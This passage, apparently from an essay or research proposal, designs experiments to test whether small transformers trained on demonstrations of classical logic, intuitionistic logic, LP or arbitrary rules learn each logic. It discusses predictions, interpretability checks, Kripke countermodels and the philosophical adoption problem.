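A direct test would train small transformers from random parameters, each on demonstrations that follow classical logic, intuitionistic logic, LP or an arbitrary set of rules. The models would have the same architecture, vocabulary and amount of training data, and each set of rules would need several runs to separate its effect from chance. For scale, *To See the Unseen* (2026) trained a ten-layer transformer on generated problems with 5 to 20 predicates and up to 40 rules.

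The same formulas could be used for every logic. An and colleagues numbered all the propositions that can be built from a fixed set of letters, which let them draw a representative sample by choosing random numbers. In this experiment, a program would label each argument as valid or invalid in each logic. A demonstration would give the premises and a proposed conclusion, followed by a derivation or a counterexample.

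The arbitrary rules might allow inferring p from "if p then q" and q, which all three logics reject, and forbid inferring p from "p and q", which all three accept. If no rule's conclusion is longer than its longest premise, a program can list everything that follows from the premises and label the rest as not following. A model trained on these rules would help show whether training can teach any consistent set of rules or whether it works better for rules backed by a coherent account of truth or proof.

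One test would replace familiar words with invented ones. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) wrote arguments about whether "the flugel was blimmed", so that a model could not rely on knowledge of the subject. For a network trained from scratch, the invented words should be made of tokens that appeared in its training data, because it would have learned nothing about other tokens.

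Another test would use longer proofs than those in training. A model might fail this test because of its network design, regardless of its logic. In a separate experiment on arithmetic modulo 3, Li trained networks on five-step chains and tested them on 500 steps. A network built from modules averaged 99.96% accuracy, and a transformer averaged 99.24%. Simpler networks fell to chance by 50 steps, although they had learned the single steps almost as well.

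The most important test would use the four disputed patterns. The training data should omit these patterns and their close variants so that a model cannot memorise the verdicts, but it can still contain enough information to determine them. For example, the intuitionistic demonstrations could label Peirce's law, "if (if p then q) then p, then p", as unprovable. Adding this law to intuitionistic logic produces classical logic, so a model that has learned the system should also reject "p or not p".

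Classical logic accepts all four patterns, so a model that called every argument valid would get a perfect classical score. The test therefore also needs arguments that all three logics reject, such as "p or q, therefore p". The arbitrary rules are a further check because they accept some arguments that classical logic rejects.

### What the main views predict

If Levine is right that models copy human methods of thinking from text, they should be able to copy other methods too. Each of the four models should apply its own rules to the disputed patterns, including with new words and in somewhat longer proofs. Holliday and colleagues count disjunctive syllogism as uncontroversially valid. In their example, the premises are that Fido is either inside or in the garden, and that he is not in the garden. The LP model should not conclude from these premises that Fido is inside.

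Shao and Cheng expect imitation to be shallower, with the models doing well on arguments that resemble their demonstrations but failing on the disputed patterns and on proofs with an unfamiliar structure. The models might write derivations in the right format but include steps that the logic they were trained on forbids. If all four models failed in this way, none would have learned a general rule.

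The view that the task determines the procedure is harder to apply here, because each logic sets a different task. A modest version predicts that models trained on the same logic would develop similar methods even if their demonstrations presented the proofs differently. A stronger version predicts that capable reasoners tend towards classical logic whatever they are shown. In that case, even without seeing a classical demonstration, the intuitionistic model should start accepting "p or not p", and the LP model should start accepting disjunctive syllogism. This drift might come from a preference for simple rules, since two truth values are simpler than three. However, Krestnikov's models showed no general preference for a true rule over a coherent false one, which is some evidence against such a drift.

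If the elicitation view is right, a pretrained model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations should need few classical examples and many more LP ones, and it should return to ordinary answers on problems unlike those in fine-tuning. The view makes no prediction about networks with random parameters, because they have no abilities to bring out.

A theoretical argument predicts the opposite, that the classical model should do worst. *Limitations of and lessons from the learning of large language models* draws on a correspondence between proofs and computer programs. The programs for intuitionistic proofs can run one local part at a time, but those for classical proofs need connections between distant parts. The paper argues that language models cannot learn these connections because they examine relatively short sequences. The argument is weak for short problems, since a transformer can attend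 to the whole problem and proof at once. Tarau (2026), in *On the (Intuitionistic) Logic of Next-Token Prediction*, describes next-token prediction as a form of intuitionistic inference. This is a mathematical model of the prediction process, and it does not imply that a language model's arguments will be intuitionistic.

### Own logic or classical logic with exceptions

Correct answers would not show how a model reached them. The intuitionistic model might have learned to judge arguments by classical standards and then reject those that resemble its labelled non-theorems. Similarly, Llama-3.1-8B calculates with months by doing ordinary addition and then converting the total to a month.

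Researchers could look for a classical verdict in the model's middle layers and use activation patching to test whether the final answer depends on it. In the LP model, they could also look for a representation of "both". Replacing "p is true" with "p is both" should stop the model from accepting arguments that depend on p not being false. Li ran a similar test on the Kleene network, replacing the activity for a true input with the activity for an unknown one. The verdict changed from true to unknown in all 4,898 "or" problems where the other input did not already settle the answer.

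Kurt Gödel proved in 1932 that no finite truth table captures intuitionistic logic, so there is no short list of truth values to look for. A network that fully learned this logic would have to search for proofs or counterexamples in some form.

Finding a relevant signal in a model does not show that the model uses it. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B to classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and it chose the expected label for 55% of them. A probe separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 79% (chance is 50%). Lee did not intervene on the signal and draws no conclusion about whether the model used it.

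### Proofs do not show what a logic rejects

Every argument valid in intuitionistic logic or LP is also classically valid, so a classical reasoner could have written every correct proof in either training set, just as someone who forgets to carry could have written every sum in a set where no sum requires carrying. A model trained only on intuitionistic proofs would give a low probability to a step from "not not p" to p, but it would do the same for any step it had never seen. For a model to learn to reject arguments as invalid, its training data have to include arguments labelled invalid.

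LP needs particular care because it has the same theorems as classical logic and differs only in which arguments with premises are valid. No number of examples labelling single statements as provable or unprovable would distinguish the two.

The labels also have to be right. Andrieu and Sileo labeled an argument invalid only when they had a countermodel, a small imagined case in which the premises hold and the conclusion does not. They never treated a failed search for a proof as evidence of invalidity, because the program may have stopped too soon. For their balanced set of problems, a separate program checked each countermodel.

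For intuitionistic logic, the countermodels can be Kripke models. *A Constructive Logic with Classical Proofs and Refutations (Extended Version)* (2021) defines a Kripke model as a partially ordered set of worlds, where any basic statement true at one world remains true at later ones. We can think of the worlds as stages of knowledge. "Not p" holds at a stage only if p does not hold at that stage or any later one.

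Two stages are enough to refute both classical patterns that intuitionistic logic rejects. Suppose p has no proof now but will have one later. Then p does not hold now, and neither does "not p", because p holds later. So "p or not p" fails now. "Not p" fails at both stages, so "not not p" holds now even though p does not.

### Unequal difficulty, ordinary text and reward

Some of the logics are harder than others. For a formula with five letters, a classical truth table has 2⁵ = 32 rows and an LP table has 3⁵ = 243. Deciding whether a formula is an intuitionistic theorem is harder still in the worst case, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, and the smallest countermodel to a non-theorem can be very large. If the model trained on intuitionistic logic scored lowest, the reason might therefore be the difficulty of its task rather than a bias towards another logic.

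Researchers could first compare the models on arguments that have the same label in all three logics, and keep the formulas small enough for each model to do well on them. The direction of the errors would also help distinguish difficulty from a drift towards classical logic. If the task were too hard, a model should wrongly accept some arguments and wrongly reject others, while a model drifting towards classical logic should mostly accept arguments that it ought to reject.

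Adding ordinary text would weaken the experiment, because people often use disjunctive syllogism, such as when they look for keys or rule out suspects. The reasoning in such text isn't purely classical either. Holliday and colleagues point out that philosophers and linguists almost universally reject the classical treatment of "if", which makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. A model that learned English alongside LP might move towards everyday reasoning instead of any textbook system.

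Even text about logic tends to favour the classical system. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on formal derivations before ordinary language, and their rules included excluded middle ("p or not p"), double negation and disjunctive syllogism. Training matched versions with different rule lists would show whether the benefit to language learning depended on classical logic.

Researchers using reinforcement learning would still have to choose a logic, because the program that rewards correct verdicts has to apply one. A proof checker such as Lean can verify an intuitionistic proof, but it also accepts proofs by excluded middle unless the researcher rules out the axiom they depend on. If a model trained on intuitionistic demonstrations began to reason more classically under a checker that accepts both, the reward could have caused the change. Measuring how much of this reward it takes to override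 what the model learned from the demonstrations could be a useful experiment.

### A rule as a sentence and a rule in use

A model might write "a contradiction does not imply everything" and still draw arbitrary conclusions from contradictions. An old philosophical puzzle explains why knowing a rule in words can fall short of using it. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue from 1895, the Tortoise accepts two premises:

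- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant a further statement (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z, so Achilles needs it to grant D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they have more than a thousand such statements, and the Tortoise still has not accepted Z.

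Each addition gives the Tortoise another premise, but the Tortoise still lacks the step from premises to conclusion. A computer that stores "from p and 'if p then q', infer q" in a list of sentences is in the same position unless some part of its program carries out the inference.

Kripke developed the puzzle in the 1970s, and Romina Padró (who now publishes as Romina Birman) named it the *adoption problem*. *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (Fairbank and Hlobil, 2025) illustrates it with someone who cannot infer particular cases from general statements. This person believes that all ravens are black and knows that a closed box contains a raven, but cannot say what colour it is. A friend explains that every universal statement implies each of its instances. The person believes the friend, but the principle is itself a universal statement, so applying it to the raven requires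 the ability the person lacks, and anyone who already has that ability does not need the principle.

Philosophers disagree about how much this rules out. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) hold that basic reasoning skills cannot be adopted in this way, but that people who have them can still revise their logic. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, treat inference as a practical skill. As Fairbank and Hlobil explain their view, a coach could tell someone what to infer in case after case until they could do it alone. *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem* (2025), a master's thesis, similarly argues that people acquire logical concepts by taking part in activities such as a game of seeking and finding objects.

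Training on demonstrations is much closer to coaching than to accepting a principle. It adjusts the network's parameters until the right next step becomes probable, without the network first having to understand a statement of the rule. The adoption problem therefore gives no reason to think that this training must fail. Its defenders accept that other causes, even a blow to the head, can change how someone infers. They deny only that accepting a principle can rationally produce the change.

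A prompt that states a rule works differently from training on worked arguments, because the model must already be able to apply stated rules. The proposed experiment could separate the ability to state rules from the ability to use them by training one model only on statements of the rules and another only on worked arguments. The first model might be able to recite the rules of LP but not use them, and the reverse might be true of the second. If the first model could also use the rules, its training must have given it a general ability to turn instructions into inferences.

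Moving from classical logic to intuitionistic logic or LP also means giving up some inferences, which the adoption problem does not address. A pretrained model could learn to produce statements rejecting excluded middle and still use it in long proofs, so testers would have to check its derivations as well as its stated principles.

### What models trained on human text would add

If each small model followed the logic it was trained on in every test, and interventions confirmed that it did not compute classical verdicts first, this would show that demonstrations can determine which inferences a network makes. It would still be unclear whether demonstrations are the main reason a model trained on human text reasons as it does.

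Human text contains evidence about the world as well as demonstrations. A character in a story may argue that Fido must be inside, and someone may then find Fido there. A model that reasons by disjunctive syllogism will predict the ending better, even if the story omits the argument. In the proposed experiment, the labels would follow whichever logic the researcher chose, and the data would contain no independent facts that could count against it. If a model trained on human text accepts disjunctive syllogism, it may be imitating people, or it may have learned a rule that helps predict what happens, or both.

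A failure in small models would not be conclusive either, because a network with a few million parameters might tend towards classical logic or memorise patterns where a larger one would learn the logic it was shown. Large models have also been trained on descriptions of all three logics, so they may be able to reason in each while using only one by default. To find out how much of these models' reasoning comes from human demonstrations, researchers would have to remove ordinary reasoning from the pretraining text and keep the facts, but much of what people write about the world is the product of such reasoning.
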